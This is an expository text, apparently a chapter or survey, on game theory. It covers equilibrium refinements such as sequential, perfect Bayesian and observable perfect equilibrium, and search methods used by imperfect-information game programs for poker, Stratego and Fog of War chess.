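Selten's Horse has two groups of equilibria, as Neugebauer, Sadrieh and Selten (2025) set out in *Taming Selten's Horse with Impulse Response*. In one, Players 1 and 2 go across, and Player 3 would choose left with probability at most 1/4. In the other, Player 1 goes down, Player 3 chooses left, and Player 2 would go across with probability at least 1/3.

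Selten considered the equilibria in which Player 1 goes down unreasonable, because they depend on Player 2 planning to go across, which Player 2 would not do if given the chance to move. Player 2 never gets to move in these equilibria, so any plan is a best response. But if Player 1 did go across, Player 2 would expect Player 3 to choose left, and would get 4 by going down and only 1 by going across. Player 1 would also get 4 if Player 2 went down, and so would not want to go down in the first place.

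Player 2 would know which node the game had reached, but no subgame starts there because Player 3's information set also contains the node that follows when Player 1 goes down. Cutting the tree at Player 2's node would split that information set.

In *Selten's Horse*, Sadanand and Tsakas (2023) defend the equilibria that Selten rejected. They argue that Player 2's plan to go across is not really a threat, because everyone knows that the payoffs 4, 4, 0 cannot come from an equilibrium. Player 3 would not choose left if they expected the others to go across and then down. This seems to me to miss Selten's point, which is about what Player 2 should do if Player 1 goes across while Player 3 still expects Player 1 to go down.

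People in the laboratory did not follow Selten's theory either. Neugebauer and colleagues had students choose how often to play each action in 100 automated rounds per period. When the same three people stayed together for up to two hours, 73% of rounds ended with Player 1 going down and Player 3 going left, and only 10% with both going across. Among strangers, the figures were 37% and 17% in the shorter sessions and 41% and 16% in the longer ones. The first outcome, which Selten rejected, pays all three players more, which may explain its popularity. But Player 2's most common choice, made about 38% of the time, was to go down in all 100 rounds, which fits his argument if Player 2 expected Player 3 to choose left.

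### Sequential equilibrium

Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Sequential Equilibria*, made beliefs part of the solution. They replaced a set of strategies with an *assessment*, which consists of a behaviour strategy for every player and a belief at every information set, including those that play never reaches. An assessment is a *sequential equilibrium* if it meets two conditions:

- **Sequential rationality.** At every information set, the mover's strategy gives the highest expected payoff for the rest of the game, given their belief there and the other players' strategies.
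- **Consistency.** The assessment is the limit of a sequence of assessments in which every action has positive probability and every belief comes from Bayes' rule.

One can think of the small probabilities in the sequence as mistakes, or "trembles". With trembles, play reaches every information set with positive probability, so Bayes' rule determines the beliefs at each one. As the trembles shrink to zero, these beliefs approach those in the assessment.

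At γ = 0, let Player 1 tremble by betting the Jack with probability ε/3, the Queen with probability ε² and the King with probability ε. If Player 2 holds the Queen, the belief in the Jack is

(ε/3)/(ε/3 + ε) = 1/4

for every ε, and so also in the limit. Player 2 may therefore call a third of the time, and the equilibrium is sequential.

Other trembles give other beliefs. If Player 1 bets the Jack and the King by mistake equally often, the belief is 1/2 and Player 2 should always call, so Player 1 would gain by betting the King. Consistency alone allows any belief between 0 and 1 here, but Player 2 is indifferent between calling and folding only at 1/4. That belief shows that a rational Player 2 could call a third of the time, but it does not explain why Player 2 does so. In the game with a bet of 4, no belief could justify folding the King, so sequential rationality excludes that plan.

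In Selten's horse, sequential rationality also eliminates every equilibrium in which Player 1 goes down, but those in which Players 1 and 2 both go across survive. Let μ be the probability Player 3 assigns to Player 1 having gone down. Player 3's expected payoff is 2μ from left and 1 − μ from right, so Player 3 is indifferent when μ = 1/3. This belief is consistent because Player 2 may tremble twice as often as Player 1. If μ is below 1/3, Player 3 must choose right.

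The program in *A Symbolic Sequential Equilibria Solver for Game Theory Explorer* (Graf, Engesser and Nebel, 2024) found all these equilibria in about three seconds, though its running time can grow extremely fast with the size of the game. Graf, Engesser and Nebel point out that Osborne and Rubinstein's textbook discusses only the case μ = 1/3, which shows how easy it is to miss some equilibria by hand.

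Cao and Dang (2025), in *A Characterization of Sequential Equilibrium through ε-Perfect γ-Sequential Equilibrium*, prove that we can check whether a consistent assessment is rational by comparing the actions at one information set at a time, holding all other choices fixed, without checking plans that change several decisions at once.

Selten's solution, *trembling-hand perfect* equilibrium, is somewhat stricter than sequential equilibrium. It requires each player's strategy to be optimal against the trembles, whereas Kreps and Wilson use trembles only to produce beliefs. Selten proved that every finite game with perfect recall has at least one perfect equilibrium, so each also has a sequential equilibrium. Pimienta and Shen, in *On the Equivalence between (Quasi-)Perfect and Sequential Equilibrium*, show that the two concepts coincide in generic games, meaning all games except those whose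 payoffs happen to be related in some special way.

People have found consistency the hardest part of the definition to justify. Cao and Dang report that Kreps and Wilson were themselves dissatisfied with it, and that Osborne and Rubinstein called it a "rather opaque technical assumption". It is also unclear why a player surprised by an action should assume it was a mistake. In his survey *Strategic Equilibrium* (2002), van Damme contrasts this assumption with *forward induction*, in which players interpret an unexpected action, whenever they can, as part of a sensible plan. In *Agnostic Sequential Rationality* (2023), Milchtaich objects that a sequential equilibrium imposes a single, arbitrary system of beliefs on the players, and offers a stricter concept that does not.

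### Perfect Bayesian equilibrium

A simpler approach drops the sequences of trembles. Bonanno starts with *weak sequential equilibrium*, which keeps sequential rationality but requires Bayes' rule only at information sets that play reaches. At all other sets, players may hold any beliefs.

Weak sequential equilibrium allows any belief at an information set that play does not reach, which is too permissive. Suppose Player 1 can quit, or pay half a chip to have a bent coin tossed under a cup. The coin lands heads 60% of the time. Player 2 then names a face, winning a chip from Player 1 if right and paying one if wrong. Player 1 can expect to gain at most 0.2 chips from the guess, which does not cover the fee, so Player 1 quits. In a weak sequential equilibrium, Player 2 may be certain that the coin would show tails, and plan to say "tails", even though Player 1's decision to pay cannot affect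 the coin. The toss also begins a subgame in which saying "tails" is a mistake, so a weak sequential equilibrium need not be subgame perfect.

A *perfect Bayesian equilibrium* closes this gap. It requires players to be sequentially rational and to use Bayes' rule wherever it applies, including after a surprise. Once Player 1 has paid, the known probabilities of the toss apply again, so Player 2 must assign probability 0.6 to heads. Authors disagree about what else to require. Bonanno bases one version on a theory of belief revision from philosophy and computer science, which describes how people should change their beliefs when they learn that something they had ruled out is true.

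Perfect Bayesian equilibrium is weaker than sequential equilibrium because it does not require beliefs to be derived from a sequence of trembles. Its looser versions let two players who see the same unexpected move explain it in incompatible ways, whereas sequential equilibrium requires them to derive their beliefs from the same sequence. The difference disappears in Kuhn poker at γ = 0, where only Player 2 sees the unexpected bet and both concepts allow any belief about whether Player 1 holds the Jack or the King.

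### Beliefs that fit no strategy

A player who reaches an unexpected information set might look for a set of strategies that would explain how play got there. Kreps and Wilson had claimed that consistent beliefs always allow such an explanation, but Kreps and Ramey (1987) showed in *Structural Consistency, Consistency, and Sequential Rationality* that they do not.

Strass's employer, who invites one of two candidates and turns to the other after a refusal, can illustrate the problem. Let the employer pick the first candidate by tossing a fair coin, and suppose that in equilibrium both A and B refuse. A landlord who wants to let a flat to the new employee hears that somebody has accepted, but not who, or whether that person was the first choice. The landlord's information set has four nodes:

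| Order of invitations | What happened | Probability if A accepts with probability a and B with probability b |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | A accepted | a/2 |
| A, then B | A refused, B accepted | (1 − a)b/2 |
| B, then A | B accepted | b/2 |
| B, then A | B refused, A accepted | (1 − b)a/2 |

If both candidates accept by mistake with the same small probability, the four nodes become equally likely as that probability goes to zero. A belief of 1/4 in each is therefore consistent, but no values of a and b produce it. The two nodes where A accepted are equally likely only if a = 0 or b = 0, which gives some of the four nodes probability zero.

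The landlord could reach this belief by thinking that either A always accepts and B never does, or B always accepts and A never does, with equal probability. Kreps and Ramey considered allowing such combinations of strategies. The drawback is that the landlord then treats the candidates' choices as correlated, although A and B decide independently.

The economist Jörgen Weibull replied that examples of this type need information sets without a common order in time, like those of the two candidates (reported in Jakobsen, Sørensen and Conitzer, 2018, *Timeability of Extensive-Form Games*). He therefore proposed using sequential equilibrium only for games whose information sets have a chronological order. Jakobsen and colleagues go further and argue that players with a sense of time could not play the other games as drawn. Weibull's proposal limits the scope of the theory without repairing it,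 but sequential equilibrium would still apply to Kuhn poker, where the order of the decisions is fixed, and to most card games played in turn.

### An opponent who has already made a mistake

Refinements based on trembles allow for every possible mistake by every player. During play, a player often knows more than this, having just seen the opponent make a particular mistake. Ganzfried (2022), in *Observable Perfect Equilibrium*, proposes considering only mistakes that are consistent with what the player has seen.

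In Ganzfried's poker example, each player antes half a dollar. Player 1 has a sure winner or a sure loser, with probability 1/2 each, and can check, bet 1 or bet 2. Player 2 can call or fold. In equilibrium, Player 1 bets 2 with every winner and two thirds of the losers, and never bets 1. Player 2 calls a bet of 2 a third of the time.

Player 1 would gain by betting 1 with a loser if Player 2 called that bet less than half the time, and with a winner if Player 2 called it more than two thirds of the time. Every calling probability from 1/2 to 2/3 gives a Nash equilibrium, and Ganzfried proves that all of these equilibria are also trembling-hand perfect. It is enough to choose trembles that make a player who bets 1 twice as likely to hold the winner as the loser, because Player 2 is then indifferent between calling and folding.

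An *observable perfect equilibrium* starts from the bet that Player 2 has seen. It requires Player 1 to make that bet with some small total probability, but lets Player 1 choose the hands and otherwise play as well as possible. The small probability then shrinks to zero. If Player 2 calls with probability α, betting 1 instead of playing correctly costs Player 1

2/3 − α with a winner and 2α − 1 with a loser.

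Player 1 will make the forced mistake with whichever hand reduces their expected payoff less. When α is below 5/9, that is the losing hand, so Player 2 should always call. When α is above 5/9, it is the winning hand, so Player 2 should always fold. Only α = 5/9 is stable, and the mistake then reduces Player 1's expected payoff by exactly 1/9 with either hand. This calling probability also maximizes the gain Player 2 can guarantee from the mistake without knowing which hand Player 1 holds.

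The answer still depends on how Player 2 interprets the bet. Ganzfried notes that an opponent who bets 1 may think 1 is the best size. In that case, Player 2 should treat the game as one in which 1 is the only bet allowed, and call half the time. If Player 2 has records of how this opponent or similar players behave, Ganzfried recommends using them instead of any equilibrium.

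## Why a position cannot be valued on its own

A player who faces an unexpected bet needs a belief about the opponent's hand, and the rest of the game does not determine that belief. A chess program does not have this problem. It can look a few moves ahead, estimate the value of each position where it stops, and work backwards as though the game ended there, because those values do not depend on how the players reached the positions. When players have hidden information, the same procedure can fail even if every estimate is exactly right.

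### Subgames and public states

Classical subgames start at a single node, which leaves Kuhn poker with none except the whole game, so researchers who wanted to solve poker in parts needed a looser definition. In the one that Brown and Sandholm use, a subgame is a set of nodes that meets two conditions:

- If it contains a node, it contains every node that can follow.
- If it contains a node, it contains every node that either player cannot tell apart from it, whoever is about to move.

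Such a subgame can begin at several nodes. Suppose we try to start a subgame of Kuhn poker at one node, where the deal is QK and Player 1 has checked. Player 2 holds the King and cannot rule out JK, so the subgame must include that deal too. In JK, Player 1 holds the Jack and cannot rule out JQ. In JQ, Player 2 cannot rule out KQ, and the same reasoning adds KJ and QJ before leading back to QK. The smallest subgame containing the original node therefore begins at all six nodes that follow a check.

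These six nodes form a *public state*, the set of all nodes that look the same to a spectator who sees only public information. A public state is usually much larger than an information set. In *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games*, Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues (2020) give the example of two players who each roll one die in the open and one in secret. Each player's information set contains six nodes, one for each value of the other's hidden die, but the public state contains 36.

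A program has to consider the whole public state, including nodes that it knows are not the real one. Kubíček, Burch and Lisý (2023) show why in *Look-ahead Search on Top of Policy Networks in Imperfect Information Games*, using a small game of Battleships. Each side's last ship can be in one of two places, which makes four possible positions. Each player knows where their own ship is, so they can narrow these to two. If the program searches from only those two, it assumes that the opponent also knows where the program's ship is. The program needs at least three turns to win and an informed opponent needs two, so every plan appears to lose and the search gives no reason to prefer one shot over another. Searching from all four positions accounts for the opponent's uncertainty, so the program can find plans that have a chance of winning.

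### Rock-paper-scissors with doubled stakes

*Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Sandholm and Amos, 2018) uses a version of rock-paper-scissors in which, if either player chooses scissors, the winner gets 2 points instead of 1 and the loser loses 2. Player 1 moves first in the game tree, and Player 2 does not see the move.

If Player 1 plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, p and s, Player 2 can expect

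- 2s − p from rock,
- r − 2s from paper,
- 2p − 2r from scissors.

The game is symmetric, so its value is 0. An optimal strategy for Player 1 must therefore keep all three amounts at 0 or below. That requires 2s ≤ p, r ≤ 2s and p ≤ r, so r = p = 2s. Player 1 plays rock 40% of the time, paper 40% and scissors 20%, and by symmetry so does Player 2. Against Player 2's strategy, each of Player 1's actions is worth 0.

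Suppose Player 1 looks one step ahead, as a chess program would, and assigns those values to the three nodes that follow the move. All three moves then have a value of 0, so every strategy looks equally good, including always playing rock, which loses a point per game to an opponent who notices. The probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 cannot be calculated from these values.

The method worked for Amy and Beth because Beth heard the offer before she answered. Here Player 2 does not see Player 1's move, so Player 2's best reply depends on how likely each move was. Each node is worth 0 only as long as Player 2 has no reason to change strategy, and Player 1 gives Player 2 a reason by moving away from the equilibrium.

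Brown, Sandholm and Amos keep the shortened tree but let the opponent make one last choice where the tree ends. Each option is a complete strategy for the rest of the game, and the opponent must choose the same option at all nodes they cannot tell apart. In the example, the options "always rock", "always paper" and "always scissors" are enough to restore the original game. Brown, Sandholm and Amos proved that with enough options, any solution of the shortened game is part of a Nash equilibrium of the full one. Listing every strategy is impossible in poker, but fewer than ten options worked very well. Their program beat two earlier leading poker programs while running on a four-core processor with 16 GB of memory.

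### Coin Toss

Even a full search to the end of the game can go wrong if it starts partway through. Brown and Sandholm show this with a game called Coin Toss. A fair coin lands heads or tails, and only Player 1 sees it. Player 1 can sell the coin, which on average earns $0.50 if it landed heads and loses $0.50 if it landed tails. Player 1 can instead play, and Player 2 then guesses how the coin landed. Player 1 loses $1 if the guess is right and wins $1 if it is wrong.

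Let q be the probability that Player 2 guesses heads. Playing is worth 1 − 2q to Player 1 when the coin shows heads and 2q − 1 when it shows tails.

- If q is below 1/4, playing beats selling with heads but not with tails. Player 1's average over both faces is (1 − 2q − 1/2)/2 = 1/4 − q.
- If q is above 1/4, Player 1 sells heads and plays tails, for an average of (1/2 + 2q − 1)/2 = q − 1/4.

Player 2 wants to make this average as small as possible. Its minimum is 0, at q = 1/4, so Player 2's optimal strategy is to guess heads 25% of the time.

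If the sale values are swapped, Player 1 loses $0.50 by selling heads and gains $0.50 by selling tails. With heads, playing is now better than selling when q is below 3/4, and with tails, when q is above 3/4. Player 1's average payoff becomes the distance between q and 3/4.

| Probability that Player 2 guesses heads | Player 1's average, original game | Player 1's average, sale values swapped |
|---|---|---|
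| 0 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| 1/4 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 3/4 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1 | 3/4 | 1/4 |

Player 2 should now guess heads 75% of the time, even though the part of the tree where Player 2 guesses still has the same two nodes, guesses and payoffs. The only change is to the payoff of an option that Player 1 did not take.

Knowing the right belief would not help Player 2 either. By the indifference principle, Player 2 must think heads and tails equally likely in both versions. With that belief every guess is worth 0, so Player 2 has no reason to prefer 25% to 75% or 100%. But Player 2 needs a specific mixture to keep Player 1 from gaining by playing one face more often than the other, and that mixture depends on the sale values.

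### Unsafe and safe solving

Programs still have to solve large games in parts. A program typically computes a rough strategy for the whole game in advance, called a *blueprint*, and then works out a better strategy for the part it reaches during play. The obvious way is to assume that both players have followed the blueprint so far, calculate the resulting beliefs, and use them to solve the rest of the game. Brown and Sandholm call this *unsafe* subgame solving.

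Suppose the blueprint for Coin Toss has Player 1 play three quarters of the time with heads and half the time with tails. Player 2 guesses heads half the time and tails a quarter of the time, and otherwise forfeits, which gives Player 1 the dollar. Player 1's best response is to sell with heads and play with tails, which earns $0.50 on average.

Under the blueprint, the coin shows heads with probability (3/4)/(3/4 + 1/2) = 3/5 when Player 1 plays. Unsafe solving therefore makes Player 2 guess heads every time. Player 1 can still sell heads and play tails, and now averages $0.75. Player 2's new strategy no longer loses money by forfeiting, but it is worse than the blueprint.

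The safe method drops the assumption about what the opponent has done. Neil Burch, Michael Johanson and Michael Bowling introduced it in 2014 under the name *resolving*. For Coin Toss, the program solves this modified game:

1. Chance picks heads or tails with probability 1/2 each. Player 1's earlier choices do not affect these weights.
2. Player 1 sees the coin and may opt out for a guaranteed payment, which is what the best response to the blueprint would earn by playing. This is 0 with heads and $0.50 with tails.
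3. If Player 1 stays in, Player 2 guesses as before.

Player 2 can always hold Player 1 to the guaranteed payments by following the blueprint, so no solution lets Player 1 earn more than those payments by staying in. If Player 2 never forfeits, this requires 1 − 2q ≤ 0 and 2q − 1 ≤ 1/2, so q must lie between 1/2 and 3/4. Player 1 then averages between $0.25 and $0.50 over the whole game, which is no more than it averages against the blueprint.

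The best strategy, q = 1/4, falls outside this range because it would let Player 1 earn $0.50 by playing heads, and the blueprint allowed only 0. But Player 1 could already get $0.50 by selling, so Player 2 loses nothing by allowing this. Brown and Sandholm call the difference a *gift* and add it to the guaranteed payment, which extends the range down to 1/4. The gift may not exist if the program later improves its play after a sale too, since a sale may then be worth less than $0.50. Their guarantee therefore uses a cautious lower estimate of the gift.

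They measured the methods by *exploitability*, which is how much more a strategy loses to a best response than an equilibrium strategy would. The next table gives the results for a reduced version of Texas hold'em, in thousandths of a big blind (a compulsory opening bet) per hand. Each blueprint sorted similar hands into groups and treated the hands in a group as identical, and some blueprints used more groups than others.

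| Groups of hands in the blueprint | Blueprint alone | Unsafe solving | Resolving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 283.7 | 65.6 | 179.6 |
| 2,000 | 165.2 | 38.2 | 101.7 |
| 30,000 | 41.4 | 396.8 | 23.1 |

Unsafe solving did much better than resolving on the two cruder blueprints, but it made the best blueprint almost ten times as exploitable. Resolving never made a blueprint worse, but its gains were modest.

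One reason for the modest gains is that the modified game has many equilibria. In Coin Toss, one of them is the blueprint itself, including its plan to forfeit. If Player 1 always opts out, Player 2 never has to guess, so planning to forfeit does not lower Player 2's payoff. The poker player who planned to fold the King to a bet that never came had the same problem, and the remedy is similar. *Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games* (Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) makes the opponent stay in with some small probability, so that forfeiting does lower Player 2's payoff. In standard test games, this reduced exploitability by more than half in some cases, and resolving then improved on the blueprint about as much as unsafe solving did, without the risk.

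A program can also limit the damage by staying close to the blueprint. In *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games*, Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm (2026) penalise a new strategy for its distance from the old one, and prove that a good blueprint and a heavy penalty keep the change small. A program that applies this method to one part of the game at a time can still become more exploitable in the worst case. In Battleships, programs that improved their strategy during play won more than 80% of games against opponents that did not.

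### The referee game

Safe solving fixes the search but still needs values from outside the subgame. Another approach is to define a position more broadly, so that it has a value of its own.

The public state does not determine the value of a position. In Kuhn poker, a spectator sees the same check whichever optimal strategy Player 1 uses, but Player 1's expected payoff after the check depends on the strategy. One optimal strategy checks every card, so the expected payoff after a check is the value of the game, −1/18. Another bets every King and a third of the Jacks. Of the hands it checks, 2/5 are Jacks, which lose 1 on average, and 3/5 are Queens, which lose 1/3 on average, so the expected payoff after a check is −(2/5 + 1/5) = −3/5.

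The missing ingredient is the probability of each hand. Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues explain how to include it with a thought experiment. Two players each receive one card from a pack of 52, and can fold, call or raise. In the ordinary game, they look at their cards. In the modified game, only a referee does:

1. On their turn, a player announces a probability for each of the three actions with each of the 52 cards they might hold. An announcement is therefore a list of 156 numbers.
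2. The referee looks at the player's real card, draws an action using the probabilities announced for that card, and carries it out.
3. Everyone heard the announcement and sees the action, so everyone can use Bayes' rule to update the probabilities of the player's cards.

Suppose Player 1 played Kuhn poker this way and announced a strategy of betting every King and a third of the Jacks. If the referee then bet for Player 1, both players would know that Player 1's range was 1/4 Jacks and 3/4 Kings.

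Both players in the referee's game always have the same information, so it is a game of perfect information, like chess. Each position consists of the public actions and 104 probabilities, one for each card each player might hold. Such a position is an example of a *public belief state*, which combines what everyone has seen with the commonly known probability distributions over all players' private states.

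In a two-player zero-sum game, every public belief state has a single value. One can treat the rest of the game as a new game that starts with chance dealing the hands according to the state's probabilities. That game is also zero-sum, so each player's expected payoff is the same in all its equilibria. This argument fails for games with more players or with shared interests, where a player's expected payoff can differ between equilibria. Even in two-player zero-sum games, the value of a particular hand need not be unique, as in Kuhn poker.

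With these values, looking one step ahead works again. In the modified rock-paper-scissors, the state after Player 1's move is the triple of probabilities r, p and s, and its value to Player 1 is

V(r, p, s) = −max(2s − p, r − 2s, 2p − 2r),

because Player 2 will take the best of the three replies.

| Player 1's probabilities for rock, paper, scissors | Value to Player 1 | A best reply |
|---|---|---|
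| 1, 0, 0 | −1 | Paper |
| 1/2, 1/2, 0 | −1/2 | Paper |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | −1/3 | Rock |
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 0 | Any |

Player 1 now has to maximize V, which is negative everywhere except at the probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The drawback is the size of the problem. *Nash Approximation Gap in Truncated Infinite-horizon Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) notes that there are uncountably many public belief states even when the original game has finitely many states, actions and observations.

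### What the value assumes

The value of a public belief state assumes that the players' strategies are common knowledge, because the referee makes each player announce one. Real opponents don't announce their strategies. Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that anyone who plays the same opponent often enough will eventually learn how that opponent plays. This is a fair argument for a fixed program that thousands of people can study. It is much less convincing for two strangers playing a few hands, whose beliefs about each other's cards may not be consistent with each other or with either player's real strategy.

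Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2023), in *Abstracting Imperfect Information Away from Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, point out that the announcements also let players who move later "slack off". Once Player 1 has announced 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, every reply is worth 0, so Player 2 loses nothing by announcing rock every time. This is an equilibrium of the referee's game because Player 1 has already moved and cannot take advantage of it. In the original game, Player 1 could exploit it by playing paper every time. The two games have the same value, but an equilibrium of the referee's game can give a strategy that is as exploitable as any in the original.

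One remedy is to change the payoffs to include a small bonus for randomizing. Every subgame then has only one equilibrium, which carries over to the original game. The smaller the bonus, the closer the result is to a Nash equilibrium.

Partners who share the same payoffs do not have this problem, because they have no reason to exploit each other. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) describes how such a team's problem reduces exactly to a decision problem for an imaginary coordinator, who sees only public information and tells each member what to do in each possible private state. The coordinator has to know the probabilities of all chance moves and observations, so the method is better suited to planning with known rules than to learning by trial and error.

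### Programs that use public beliefs

Three programs put these ideas into practice. DeepStack (2017), whose builders included Schmid, was the first to beat professional players at no-limit Texas hold'em. It solved the game again at every decision, using opponent values similar to the opt-out payments, and a neural network estimated the values of public belief states where its search stopped. Its builders trained the network mainly on randomly generated states, which Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues compare to learning Go by scattering stones on the board.

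Their own program, ReBeL (2020), learned instead from games against itself. It won an average of 0.165 big blinds per hand from Dong Kim, a leading professional, over 7,500 hands. It also needed a way to play safely against people who do not announce their strategies. Suppose ReBeL is Player 2 in the modified rock-paper-scissors and has calculated that Player 1 plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities 0.4001, 0.3999 and 0.2. Playing paper every time is a best response, but an opponent who expects it will win with scissors. ReBeL's search produces a long series of strategies whose average approaches an equilibrium, so it stops at a random point in the series and plays as if both players were using the strategies from that point. It may then play rock with certainty in a particular game, as long as it plays rock in 40% of games overall.

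Student of Games (2023), by Schmid and colleagues, used one method for games with and without hidden information, and expanded its tree during search. *PokaiTrainer* (2026) adapts this approach to competitive Pokémon battles, where both sides move simultaneously and each step has many possible random outcomes. Poker research also continues to use similar methods. In *Real-Time Parallel Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2026), for example, networks estimate values from the public state and each player's reach probabilities.

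### Programs that avoid them

Public belief states become impractical when players hide a lot of information. In Stratego, a board game with concealed pieces, a player's pieces can be arranged in more than 10³³ ways, compared with 1,326 possible hands in Texas hold'em. Sokota, Farina and colleagues (2023), in *The Update-Equivalence Framework for Decision-Time Planning*, explain that a search based on public beliefs has to divide its effort among all the hands a player might hold, although the player holds only one. If the players share no public information, the subgame is the entire game.

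Their program samples possible hidden states using its current strategy, plays out each available action many times, and uses the average results to adjust its strategy slightly at the current decision only, without solving a subgame. The adjustment copies one step of a learning method that improves the strategy when every decision is updated at once. In the cooperative card game Hanabi, the program did as well as or better than searches based on public beliefs, in about a hundredth of the time.

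In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) used this search in Ataraxos, a program for Stratego. One neural network chooses moves and another predicts the opponent's hidden pieces. Ataraxos cost a few thousand dollars to train and beat Pim Niemeijer, the most successful human player, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. Unlike the program, Niemeijer could adapt between games.

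Fog of War chess, in which players see only part of the board, raises a similar difficulty. A player may have a million possible positions to consider, but the set that both players commonly know to be possible can reach 10¹⁸, compared with about 1.6 million in two-player hold'em. Zhang and Sandholm's program Obscuro, described in *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025), never computes the larger set. It keeps a list of the positions that fit its observations and searches from a few hundred of them. It also discards any position from its earlier search if it knows that the opponent knows that Obscuro has ruled that position out.

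A discarded position can occasionally matter, so the method has no general guarantee. Obscuro nevertheless scored 85.1% over 1,000 games against the previous best program and outplayed the top-ranked human. It values new positions with an ordinary chess engine, which assumes both players see the whole board. Those values are wrong for the reasons Coin Toss illustrates, but the search corrects them as the tree grows.

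Some recent programs do not use search. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network for a strategy game with a hidden map by having it play against itself and reinforcing the moves that led to wins. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, the network beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

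## How poker programs compute with information sets

A program that does not search during play needs a complete behaviour strategy before play starts, so the number of information sets determines how much it has to store. The bound on the standard algorithm's running time also grows with that number.

### Counting information sets

In Texas hold'em, each player gets two private cards, and the dealer then turns up three shared cards, then a fourth, then a fifth. The players bet before the first shared cards appear and again each time shared cards are turned up. "Heads-up" means two people play. In the *limit* game, the rules fix the size of every bet and cap the number of raises, while in the *no-limit* game a player may bet any whole amount up to everything they have left.

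*Measuring the Size of Large No-Limit Poker Games* (Johanson, 2013) gives exact counts for both games. In the limit game, the cards do not affect which bets are legal, so the number of information sets in a round is the number of card combinations a player can see multiplied by the number of betting sequences that lead to a decision. On the last round, there are 56,189,515,200 combinations of private and shared cards and 5,670 betting sequences, which gives about 3.186 × 10¹⁴ information sets. The three earlier rounds add less than 1%. Each last-round information set contains 990 nodes, one for every pair of cards the opponent might hold.

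No-limit betting is harder to count because a bet in one round reduces what a player can bet in the next. Johanson's program worked forward through the rounds, recording only how many betting sequences lead to each combination of chips remaining and bet to be matched. It took nearly two days on the largest game.

| Game | Decision nodes | Information sets | Information sets after merging suits |
|---|---|---|---|
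| Kuhn poker | 24 | 12 | 12 |
| Limit hold'em | 3.16 × 10¹⁷ | 3.19 × 10¹⁴ | 1.38 × 10¹³ |
| No-limit, blinds of $1 and $2, stacks of $400 | 1.38 × 10⁵¹ | 1.39 × 10⁴⁸ | 6.00 × 10⁴⁶ |
| No-limit, blinds of $50 and $100, stacks of $20,000 | 6.31 × 10¹⁶⁴ | 6.38 × 10¹⁶¹ | 2.76 × 10¹⁶⁰ |

In the last column, hands that differ only by a swap of suits count as the same. Before any shared card appears, an Ace and King of hearts are worth the same as an Ace and King of spades, so merging such hands reduces the 1,326 starting hands to 169 without losing anything.

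Brown and Sandholm give 10¹³ decision points for the limit game and 10¹⁶¹ for the no-limit game, figures that many later papers repeat. The limit figure is the number of information sets after merging suits, but the no-limit figure is the number before merging. Counted the same way, the two games have about 10¹³ and 10¹⁶⁰ information sets with suits merged, or 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁶¹ without.

The no-limit figure also depends heavily on the size of the smallest chip. Players start with 200 big blinds in both no-limit games in the table, but the second game lets them choose among many more bet amounts, which makes it more than 10¹¹³ times larger. Johanson doubted that a player with $20,000 gains much by distinguishing a $99 bet from a $101 bet. The number of information sets measures how much work it takes to write down an exact strategy, but much of that work can be strategically pointless.

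The number of nodes in a game is also a misleading measure of how hard it is to solve. Limit hold'em has fewer possible positions than checkers, as Bowling, Burch and colleagues point out in *Heads-up Limit Hold’em Poker is Solved* (2015), but checkers was solved in 2007 and limit hold'em not until 2015. A checkers program can solve positions separately, and hidden cards prevent a poker program from doing this.

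### The sequence form

The oldest way to solve a game like Kuhn poker is to list each player's pure strategies, write down the payoff for each pair, and solve the resulting table with *linear programming*, a standard method for maximizing a quantity subject to limits on weighted sums of variables. Kuhn's table had 27 × 64 entries. The table grows exponentially with the number of information sets. Leduc hold'em, a research game with six cards and 288 information sets, has more than 10⁸⁶ pure strategies.

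In the 1990s Daphne Koller, Nimrod Megiddo and Bernhard von Stengel showed how to avoid the table by using the *sequence form*. I. V. Romanovskii had published the same idea in 1962, but few people in the West knew of it. The sequence form has one variable for each action at each information set. The variable is the product of the player's own probabilities for all the choices up to and including that action. It equals the weight w(I, a) from the proof of Kuhn's theorem.

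For Player 1 in Kuhn poker there are 12 such variables. Farina describes the constraints on them as conservation of probability, because what flows into an information set must flow out again. For the King they are

x(check K) + x(bet K) = 1,

x(fold K) + x(call K) = x(check K).

If Player 1 checks the King half the time and then always calls a bet, the values are x(check K) = 1/2, x(bet K) = 1/2, x(call K) = 1/2 and x(fold K) = 0. Dividing x(call K) by x(check K) gives the behaviour strategy's probability of calling, 1.

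The change of variables makes the expected payoff linear in each player's strategy when the other's is fixed. Suppose Player 1 has the King, Player 2 has the Queen, and the betting goes check, bet, call. With ordinary probabilities, this ending's contribution to the payoff includes Player 1's chance of checking multiplied by Player 1's chance of calling, and linear programming cannot handle products of unknowns. The sequence form replaces that product with the single variable x(call K), so the contribution is 2 × 1/6 × x(call K) × y, where y is Player 2's variable for betting the Queen after a check. The contribution of every other ending also has only one variable from each player.

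Player 1 wants the strategy that guarantees the most against a best response. The programme therefore adds a variable v for each of Player 2's six information sets, standing for what Player 1 collects from all the deals that pass through it. Since Player 2 will choose whichever action leaves Player 1 with less, v cannot exceed the result of either action. When Player 2 has the Queen and faces a bet, the two conditions are

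v ≤ (x(bet J) + x(bet K))/6 if Player 2 folds,

v ≤ (2x(bet K) − 2x(bet J))/6 if Player 2 calls.

The programme maximizes the sum of the six values of v. It has 18 unknowns, 6 equations and 12 inequalities, not counting the requirement that no probability is negative. The two limits above are equal when x(bet J) is a third of x(bet K), the same bluffing ratio that the indifference principle gave.

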